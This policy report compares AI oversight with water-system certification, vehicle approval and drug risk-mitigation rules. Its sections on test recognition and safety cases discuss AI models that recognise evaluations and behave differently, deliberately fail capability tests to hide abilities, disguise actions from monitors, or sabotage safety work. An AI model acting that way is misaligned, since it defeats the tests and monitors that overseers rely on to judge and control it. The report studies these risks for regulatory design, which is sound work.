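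Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted safety documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

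These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. They don't require auditors to be accredited, to rotate or to make surprise visits, and the developer still chooses its auditor. Illinois could fix that last problem fairly easily, because the law already lets the state charge large developers fees to cover its administrative costs. Legislators could extend those fees to pay auditors whom the state assigns, as in Gujarat.

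The bigger gap is that the auditor in Illinois checks only whether the developer has met its duties under the act, above all to follow its own safety framework. A company could keep every promise in a weak framework and get a good report. Auditors could also repeat TÜV's mistake if they read procedures without testing the product. As a simple precaution, the auditor could open an ordinary customer account without telling the developer and send requests that the filters should block. The developer would have to agree in advance not to treat such tests as misuse.

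California passed two laws on AI auditing in September. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to be registered from the start of 2029. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the client within the past year. They must also disclose any important gaps in their access. The same information would have been useful for earlier tests of frontier models.

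An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. A longer ban would protect independence better, but it would discourage people from entering a profession that is short of experts. One contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, for example, has since gone to work at Anthropic, and another at OpenAI.

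The second law creates a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. An earlier version would have let similar bodies certify developers' safety practices and decertify AI models, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much weaker. It doesn't require anyone to hire a verification organisation, and a court hearing a claim for harm may consider an audit but need not accept it as conclusive. Still, Standard 61 also began as a voluntary scheme and became important when states wrote it into their own rules.

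Legislators elsewhere are considering stricter versions. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft under which the government would license verification organisations and require large developers to hire one. Virginia's legislature ordered a study of the idea. In California, a further bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026).

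### An industry-funded body for frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different structure in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to complete the process to release a model in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar plan that month.

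A single body would remove one incentive for leniency, because developers couldn't shop around for an easier examiner, but it would still depend on their money. FINRA addresses this dependence by having more public members than industry members on its board, though public members can have conflicts of their own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends that AI companies fund shared testing equipment but not the writing of safety standards.

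The water system doesn't keep these roles so far apart. NSF led the writing of the standards and earns money by certifying products to them. The danger is limited because the committee that updates the standards balances industry, government and users, and because rival certifiers can test against the same standards. With AI, part of the test may have to stay secret, so outsiders would find it harder to notice if the standard favoured the companies that paid for it.

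Unlike a water laboratory, an AI examiner would hold secrets that make it an obvious target for foreign spies. It would have early access to every leading company's models and a record of their most dangerous abilities. This is one reason to leave the most sensitive tests to government specialists.

### Certifying without an agreed standard

Private certification usually depends on a standard precise enough for two laboratories to reach the same answer. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give the example of European specifications for HIV diagnostic tests, which set out how many experiments to run, who should run them and what results the product must achieve. By contrast, the European Commission's research service assessed eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of all of them middling or poor. That assessment is more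 than two years old, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

California's auditor law allows for this by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Two auditors could therefore use different methods on the same model and disagree, and the developer could hire the more favourable one the following year.

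Supporters of early certification reply that nobody should wait for a finished standard, because standards often grow out of certifiers' work. This has good historical support. Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, began testing electrical products for insurers in 1894 and published its first standard in 1903. The EPA gave opinions on individual water products for years before Standard 61 existed. AI evaluators have also made a start. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that a group of them has proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw from a case.

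But the water certifiers had a large advantage because chemists could already measure traces of lead or benzene, and toxicologists had methods for estimating how much was harmful. Writing the new standard mostly meant turning that knowledge into a common procedure. Writing a frontier AI standard would require working out how to measure a dangerous ability and how much of it is too much.

Secret test questions would make it harder for developers to train their models to pass, but they may not always make the scores more useful. In a computer simulation of the AI market, Dave and colleagues found that secret tests made scores match users' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to be tested, because the simulated companies and users are highly simplified.

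Auditors can do some checks with today's science. They can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in use with that of the model that testers examined, and repeat the comparison without warning. They can also check whether the filters run on all the traffic they are supposed to cover, which might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biology filters sooner, and whether the company reported serious incidents within the legal deadline.

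Deciding whether a model gives too much help to someone planning an attack is different. Pouget and Zuhdi report that European standards bodies have been reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. Private AI certifiers would face the same difficulty with catastrophic risks. Water certifiers can rely on the EPA's legal limits for many contaminants, but no public authority has yet set comparable limits for AI.

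## Road vehicles: self-certification, type approval and the safety case

American car makers certify their own vehicles, without the outside laboratory tests that water pipes undergo. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* compares the two sets of rules. Many manufacturers sell in both markets, so cars offer an unusual chance to see whether approval before sale makes a product safer.

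Legislators designed self-certification and type approval for cars with human drivers. Fixed tests suit self-driving cars poorly, so regulators have turned to the safety case, which British nuclear operators already have to write. Researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI.

### How the American system finds defects

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the American standards. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. A brake standard, for example, gives the distance within which a car must stop from a certain speed. A manufacturer can run that test itself to see whether the car passes, and NHTSA can buy the same model from a dealer and repeat the test.

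No list of standards covers everything that can go wrong, so the law also applies to defects that pose an "unreasonable risk". A company that discovers a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must then notify the owners and repair their cars for free. NHTSA collects complaints from drivers, opens investigations and can order a recall if the company refuses.

Self-certification lets new cars reach buyers quickly, but it depends on someone recognising a defect and admitting it. General Motors fitted some small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. People inside the company knew of problems with the switch for about a decade. NHTSA officials looked at crashes involving the cars in 2007 and decided not to open an investigation. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation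 fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Type approval might not have caught the defect either, since an approval authority mostly tests for problems its rules already cover.

### Whether approved cars are safer

Road deaths per person are more than twice as high in the US as in the EU. This is weak evidence about the approval systems, because Americans also drive further and on different roads. In *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of the car from that of its surroundings. They built one statistical model of injuries in cars that met EU rules and another for cars that met US rules, then applied both models to a set of American crashes and a set of European ones.

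The table gives the estimated chance that a front-seat occupant would be seriously injured or killed, given a crash severe enough to be included in the study.

| Type of crash | Cars built to US rules | Cars built to EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Front or side, American crashes | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front or side, European crashes | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollover, American crashes | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollover, European crashes | 6.7% | 10.3% |

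European cars probably protect people better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers, but the uncertainty is large. For front and side crashes on American roads, the 95 percent interval runs from a 5.1-point advantage for EU cars to a 2.7-point advantage for US cars. *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (2015), an earlier report on the same project, also found that European driver-side mirrors were better at preventing crashes during lane changes.

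European cars need approval before sale, yet they do not do better in every type of crash. This suggests that what the rules demand matters more than who checks compliance. The evidence is weak, though. Flannagan and colleagues point out that some buyers may choose safer cars, and that makers also design for the crash ratings published for consumers. The data end around 2013, and the rules have since diverged. ETSC's *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* opposes treating American cars as equivalent, partly because several newer European requirements have no American counterpart. The United States had planned to require automatic emergency braking from 2029, but the Trump administration suspended the rule.

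Self-certification probably works as well as it does because the tests are precise. Two engineers who measure a stopping distance will get nearly the same answer, so a company that declares a false result runs a serious risk of being caught. That risk would be much smaller for an AI developer that falsely certified its own model against a standard as imprecise as "no unacceptable risk".

### The Volkswagen emissions case

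Exhaust emissions are an exception to American self-certification, because the EPA must certify a car's emissions before the maker can sell it. European authorities check emissions as part of type approval, and Volkswagen deceived both them and the EPA.

In an official test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected these conditions and turned them down in ordinary driving. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on public roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

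California's air regulator followed up with its own tests. Volkswagen recalled cars for a supposed repair, but the regulator found that it hadn't solved the problem. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. The company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

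So the approval test failed for years, but the power to refuse the next approval helped expose the truth. The EU responded by adding a test on public roads, which new types of car had to pass from September 2017. A 2018 law let the European Commission check cars already on sale and fine makers up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

### AI models that recognise tests

An AI model can recognise a test even if no one designed it to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models do this. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed these to each model and asked questions such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a genuine need.

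The main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably recognise tests at least as well. An earlier benchmark from 2025 found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model works as an agent.

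These figures describe what models can do when asked, not whether they think about being tested unprompted. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's mentions of being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 percent of cases during training. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in a different set of tests, and cautioned that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with published weights and found that all of them represent evaluation and real use differently internally.

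A model's ability to recognise a test only spoils the result if the model then behaves differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes a dangerous shortcut in 1 real task out of 100, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 90 percent of tests. The shortcut would then appear in about 1 test out of 1,000, and testers would have about a 61 percent chance of not seeing it in 500 tests. If the model behaved the same way in tests as in real tasks, that chance would be below 1 percent.

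If a model can tell that it is being tested, its results may be biased in either direction, so a regulator can't correct them by multiplying by ten. The model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it infers that its actions have no consequences. It might hide an ability, or use its knowledge that the task is a test to inflate its score.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results alongside a measure of how easily models recognise it as a test. People making safety decisions could then give less weight to a good score on an obvious test. Measuring the product in ordinary use, as the Volkswagen researchers did, also works for AI, but mostly after release. Before release, testers can use existing research methods to suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes. For most leading models, only the developer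 has the access this check needs, so a regulator would have to require it.

### Why automated driving outgrew fixed tests

A car that drives itself has to deal with fog, cyclists, police officers and badly placed cones, in combinations that no test track can reproduce. Counting accidents is slow as well. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car does better, its developer would need roughly:

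3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million = 250 million miles without a death

By the time a test fleet had driven that far, the developer would have changed the software many times.

The UN's vehicle standards forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which the Japanese co-chair explained that they rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer must do the following:

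- Run a safety management system covering the whole life of the product, which auditors check periodically.
- Define the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as types of road, speeds and weather.
- Submit a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk under those conditions.
- Support the case with simulation, track tests and drives on real roads, and show that the simulations are realistic enough to trust.
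- Record safety data in the car, monitor the fleet and report dangerous events to the authorities.

Automated driving systems must be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The rules set no numerical threshold. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case would amount to a company vouching for itself.

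The forum adopted the same rules twice because countries belong to different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, the rules form UN Regulation No. 185. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

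The United States, Canada and China voted for the version made under a 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide how much of the rules to adopt. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, may add chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until July 2027.

Regulators are already discussing amendments. Japan has raised the problem of cars in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing an action, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These cars can handle unfamiliar situations flexibly, but investigators may be unable to work out why one crashed. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company develops and updates its AI, partly to avoid reapproving every new version. That would suit frontier AI's release schedule, but it would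 leave the regulator dependent on the company's judgement about which updates are safe.

### A small safety case

American developers of automated vehicles often use a voluntary standard called UL 4600, first published in 2020. It doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe any technology. It requires a safety case, lists hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, and calls for an assessment by someone independent of its authors. A real case can run to hundreds of pages. A hypothetical fragment about closed construction zones on freeways might look like this:

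| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car enters closed construction zones no more often than a careful human driver would. |
| Argument | It detects closures from cones, signs and barriers. If it is unsure, it slows down and leaves the freeway or stops somewhere safe. |
| Evidence | The car entered none of 50,000 simulated closures, 200 on a test track and 300 on real freeways. |
| Doubt | Real road crews may place cones in ways that the simulation doesn't include. |

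If the simulation is unrealistic, the best remaining evidence is the 300 real closures. Passing all of them shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the car enters fewer than about 1 in 100. A fleet that meets 1,000 closures a week could drive into about ten of them. A reviewer might ask for more road tests, or approve freeway driving only where no work is planned.

### Waymo and control after permission

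Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, shows why permission can't be the last step. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Several had driven into construction zones, and one had tried to get past a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). The DMV considered the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

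These two findings are compatible because the cars that entered the construction zones didn't injure anyone, so the incidents never appeared in the injury statistics. Waymo also offered freeway rides in only five of its areas, so most of its miles were presumably on city streets. A regulator who waited for the average injury rate to rise would not have acted until a car hit a road worker.

Near misses can give an earlier warning. European Commission researchers tested several possible indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, on the scale that Li and colleagues used for test recognition. An AI regulator could look for similar precursors, such as an agent's failed attempts to exceed its permissions.

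The DMV's order changed one condition of Waymo's permit and left its city service running, whereas the US government's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models entirely. The DMV has no authority outside its state, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops.

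A partial restriction is attractive for AI because a regulator may hesitate to remove a product that millions of people use safely. It would be harder to enforce for AI than for cars, because a car can use a map to detect whether it is on a freeway, while a model often lacks the information to determine whether the code it is writing will run a website or a power station.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

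*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that a developer write a safety case before a major decision, such as releasing a model. A company's safety framework sets general policy, while a safety case is an argument that one system is safe enough in one setting. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, presents safety cases as a way for developers to put the plans in their frameworks into action.

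The most developed template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), concerns hacking. It starts from the claim that a model lacks the ability to add unacceptable cyber risk. The developer lists ways an attacker could use the model. For each one, it devises proxy tasks that stand in for steps of a real attack, and decides what tools the model should have and under what conditions to test it. If the model fails these tasks, and the tasks are good substitutes for the real steps, the developer can conclude that the model would be little help in a real attack.

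Developers can't keep making this kind of argument as models improve. In a safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI could claim only that the model couldn't complete a browser attack on its own. Anthropic no longer tries to show that its recent models fall below its lower threshold for biological weapons. These developers have to make the harder argument that their safeguards will hold against attackers. Models' ability to recognize tests also weakens the template, because a model could fail the proxy tasks deliberately to hide its abilities.

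The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* announced research on safety cases for models more advanced than any at the time, with a focus on autonomous models that people might lose control of. A case for such a model can't rely on the model being too weak to cause harm, so the argument might instead be that monitoring would catch harmful actions in time. Testers would then need to know how often the monitor misses deliberately disguised actions.

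Developers have begun publishing documents that resemble safety cases. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or its safety measures. The report gave several reasons for thinking the risk very low, though not negligible, and discussed where each might fail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. Most AI safety claims receive less independent scrutiny than this, but Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer and could have released the model whatever METR concluded.

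A safety case also has to be updated when the facts change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on older safety engineering, describes a case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. Anthropic made a similar update when it downgraded a conclusion of its February 2026 risk report because of the gap in its biology filters.

### One-sided arguments

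The main criticism of safety cases is that a company trying to show that its product is safe will usually convince itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer that unconsciously chooses hacking tests on which its model is unlikely to show dangerous abilities. Overconfidence and deference to senior colleagues could have similar effects.

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the type less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the key dangers and left many hazards unresolved. The people who worked on the case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The operator, the manufacturer and an independent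 adviser all contributed to the failure.

Supporters reply that the method can include the case against the product. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends a systematic search for "defeaters", information that would undermine part of the argument. One example is that evaluators under pressure may bias their choice of tasks. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds a standard form on which the author records each doubt, the assumptions behind it, how serious it would be, and the reason for accepting or dismissing it. A later reviewer can then check the reason for a dismissal and reopen the doubt if circumstances have changed.

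The forms help with honest oversights but do less about incentives, since the people who list the doubts may still want the product released. *Defeater Cards* warns that authors can manipulate numerical confidence scores to make a weak argument look rigorous. A better remedy is to pay a separate team to write the strongest case against release and have the regulator read it alongside the developer's safety case. Courts divide the work in a similar way. This would cost more and take longer, and the opposing team would need the same access to the model as the developer's staff.

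Without a safety case, however, the company still makes the same assumptions, and outsiders have more trouble finding them. The Nimrod review could trace the errors partly because the safety case recorded the reasoning behind them.

### Reporting incidents and ordering recalls

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if automated driving or advanced driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the programme for three years with less paperwork. AI laws contain similar duties but leave more to the developer's judgement.

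| | Automated vehicles, US | Frontier AI, California | Frontier AI, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Crashes that meet stated criteria | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Serious incidents, such as a death or a major disruption of infrastructure |
| Deadline | Five days for the most serious crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice |
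| Power to order a recall | NHTSA | None under SB 53 | European Commission, since August 2026 |

A crash leaves damage and usually witnesses, but someone who gets help with a weapon from an AI model has no reason to report it. The developer may never connect a later attack with the conversation. Many of the categories in California's definition also require an actual death or injury. Under a rule like that, Waymo would not have had to report the cars that drove into construction zones.

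Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much a system was used. Consumer Reports urged NHTSA to collect the number of miles each company drives with its system switched on, because ten crashes in a million miles is a much higher rate than ten in a hundred million. AI regulators would need similar figures, such as how many conversations a model handled and how many hours its agents worked. They would also want to know whether the model was operating outside the uses the developer had tested. Consumer Reports wants car makers to state the equivalent for their systems in crash reports.

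Recalling an AI model can be easier than recalling a car, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict or replace it for every user at once. Car makers have to persuade owners to visit a garage, and many owners never do, although companies can now fix some defects with a software update. A developer loses this control over a model once it publishes the weights. A recall order would then do little more than stop new downloads from the developer's site, so a regulator would have to settle most of its doubts before publication.

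## Medicines: approval with risk mitigation duties attached

A medicine can save one patient and injure another, so regulators often need an option between unconditional approval and refusal. Since 2008 the FDA has been able to approve a dangerous but useful drug on condition that the company controls who prescribes it, who takes it and which tests patients have first. AI developers have recently begun to release their most capable models in a similar way.

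The U.S. Code section *New drugs* prohibits selling a new drug across state lines without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the studies on the drug's safety and effectiveness. A company first tests the substance on animals and sends the FDA its plan for human trials, which the agency has 30 days to stop. Three phases of trials follow, and the last often includes a few thousand patients. The company then files the results, its manufacturing methods and a proposed label. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists check the file, and inspectors may visit the trial sites and the factory. For a new active ingredient, the agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six if the drug would be a major improvement.

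A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug can miss rare harms. If the drug kills 1 patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that no one in the trial will die from it. If a million people then took the drug, it would kill about 100 of them.

### The conditions the FDA can attach

In the early 2000s several approved drugs turned out to have deadly side effects. The FDA already had a voluntary programme for managing such risks, but it worked unevenly, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *The agency is not receiving timely reports from industry sponsors*. In 2007 Congress let the agency require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety plan that the drug company writes and runs and the FDA approves.

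Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, officials may require a plan if a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. They consider how many people will probably take the drug and for how long, how serious their disease is, how much the drug should help, how bad the side effects are, and whether the active ingredient is new. They can also require a plan for a drug already on sale if new evidence of danger appears, and the company then has 120 days to propose one.

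The mildest plans only provide information, through leaflets for patients or letters to doctors. The stricter tools are called "elements to assure safe use", and FDA's *What's in a REMS?* gives examples of each. Doctors may need special training or certification to prescribe the drug. Pharmacies may have to check that the doctor is certified and the patient enrolled. Some drugs are available only in hospitals that can treat a bad reaction immediately. For a drug that causes birth defects, a pharmacist may need proof of a negative pregnancy test. Other plans require regular eye tests, or a registry that follows patients during and after treatment.

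The FDA may use these stricter tools only for a drug that it would otherwise refuse or withdraw. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and must not unduly burden patients, especially those who are seriously ill or live far from a clinic. Within 30 days, the agency must publish the restrictions and explain how they will reduce the risk. The company must assess the plan after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, and again whenever it seeks approval for a new use. The FDA can fine a company that breaks the rules up to $250,000 per violation, or up to $10 million in one proceeding if the violations continue.

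Few drugs in the US need a risk mitigation plan. About 4 percent of those approved between 2014 and 2018 had one, according to *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science*. The EU, by contrast, requires some form of risk management plan with every application, as *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation* explains. The American plans have become stricter on average. In late 2014, nearly half of about 75 plans only provided information. By May 2023, 59 of 63 included at least one of the stricter tools.

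RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook for regulatory staff, notes that adjusting a risk mitigation plan is easier than withdrawing a drug. This makes officials more willing to act on early evidence, and AI regulators could use the same flexibility.

### Clozapine from 1975 to 2025

Clozapine helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Finland reported nine deaths from this side effect in 1975 (*Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias. Developments, genetics, ethnicity and disparity*). Doctors introduced weekly blood tests, and the manufacturer, Sandoz, halted development for years. The FDA approved the drug in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests.

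At first, Sandoz sold clozapine in the United States only with its own blood-testing service. The Federal Trade Commission charged that this tied the two products illegally, and Sandoz agreed to separate them. The 2007 law forbids a related abuse, in which a company uses safety restrictions to delay a generic competitor.

In 2015 the FDA combined the manufacturers' separate clozapine registries into a single REMS. Doctors and pharmacies had to be certified, patients had to enrol, and a pharmacist could not dispense the drug without a recent blood count. *ACKR1/Duffy‐null genotype testing for clozapine* gives the schedule as weekly tests for six months, fortnightly tests for the next six and monthly tests after that. A patient needed about 39 tests in the first year and 12 in each later year.

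The FDA also lowered the blood count at which treatment had to stop. The old limits had a wide but arbitrary safety margin, and they excluded many people of African and Middle Eastern ancestry whose counts are naturally low. The rules could also interrupt treatment for reasons unrelated to patients' blood counts. In November 2021, a new version of the registry worked so badly that the FDA temporarily let pharmacists dispense clozapine without the registry's authorisation.

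The agency later used 20 years of data to check whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and whether they did the tests. The risk remained, mostly in the first 18 weeks of treatment, but it was more widely known. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers agreed that testing should continue, but thought the compulsory training and paperwork were no longer necessary. The programme formally ended on 13 June 2025 (FDA, 2025). Clozapine still carries the agency's strongest warning, and the FDA still recommends the same tests, but pharmacists no longer have to see the results.

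Not everyone had wanted the programme to end. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, a national survey, found that two-thirds of the doctors who responded thought the programme's advantages outweighed its disadvantages. The survey covered only doctors who prescribed clozapine, so it missed any whom the paperwork had deterred from prescribing it.

An AI regulator could ask similar questions at fixed intervals. A filter against one kind of cyberattack may become unnecessary once software makers fix the weakness that the attack exploits. Without a scheduled review, nobody has to check whether the filter is still needed, and it might keep blocking useful work.

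### Whether the conditions work

*FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reviewed 49 early programmes and found that the FDA had judged only 7 to be meeting all their goals. Nearly half the companies' assessments left out information the FDA had requested, and the agency missed its own 60-day review target for all but one assessment. The FDA also had no reliable way to measure whether a programme made patients safer. A programme that missed one goal could still have prevented injuries, so these figures are stronger evidence of poor record-keeping than of harm.

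Later studies of the restrictions on fast-acting fentanyl products found mixed results. These products are meant only for patients who already tolerate opioids, because the dose can kill anyone else. One study found that only 35 to 55 percent of patients met that condition five years after the restrictions began. A separate study of Medicare patients found a lasting fall in prescriptions to people without known tolerance. Both findings can be true if the restrictions reduced prescribing to such patients but it remained common.

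For *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (2023), Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed four tightly restricted drugs. Most said the programmes hardly changed what they did, because they would have ordered the required tests anyway. One pointed out that the paperwork showed that a test had taken place but not whether it was done correctly. However, nearly all the doctors interviewed worked at academic medical centres, and several thought the rules were more useful for doctors who rarely saw the disease.

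Companies are also slow to finish follow-up research, as Carpenter and Ezell's figure of 26 commitments out of 85 showed. A pharmacist has to withhold the drug if a required blood test result is missing, but a company that falls behind on a study can usually keep selling its drug. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues more broadly that the agency's power peaks before a product enters the market and drops sharply afterwards.

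Congress partly addressed this at the end of 2022 for drugs approved early on preliminary evidence, when it allowed the FDA to require that the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit be under way before approval. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer, before selling a model, to start measuring how often attackers get past its safeguards and to hire the outside researchers who will check the results.

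### Vetted access to AI models

Anthropic attaches different conditions to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model. Anthropic's document *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that Fable's safeguards usually pass suspicious cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and suspicious biology questions to Opus 5. According to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, organisations must pass vetting to use Mythos, through one programme for security teams or another for life scientists.

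Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can get it with a government identity document, usually within two days. Red Team Access lets organisations develop attacks for authorised tests. They must supply evidence of their expertise, run background checks and name at most 75 users. The highest tier, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank payments, allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government review each application together.

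Most of the stricter drug restrictions have some equivalent in these programmes:

| Condition on a medicine | Equivalent in vetted AI access | Weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certified doctors and pharmacies | Verified organisations and named users | The developer certifies its own customers |
| Supply only in certain settings | Approved workspaces, company-controlled devices | The customer vouches for much of this itself |
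| Proof of safe use before supply | Confirmation that the owner has authorised each test | Nobody checks it before each request |
| Monitoring of patients | Stored conversations that the developer can examine | Some customers have exemptions |
| Patient registry | A list of who has access | It doesn't record harm to outsiders |

The bigger difference is that the FDA approves a drug company's restrictions, publishes its reasons and can order changes, whereas Anthropic writes its own conditions. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can act faster than a regulator, but a small security firm that it rejects can only apply again. No law requires Anthropic to report after 18 months on whether the programme has prevented any attacks or how much legitimate work it has delayed.

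OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is Daybreak. Its lower tier, Blue, is open to individuals and organisations, while Red is for approved organisations. OpenAI sets the conditions separately for each model. A customer with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but needs Red access to get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, requires another approval on top of Red. Anthropic's approvals extend to future models. OpenAI's approach is closer to drug law, in which a new use of a restricted drug triggers a new assessment. It is also safer, because a customer a company can trust with one model may be too careless to use a much stronger one.

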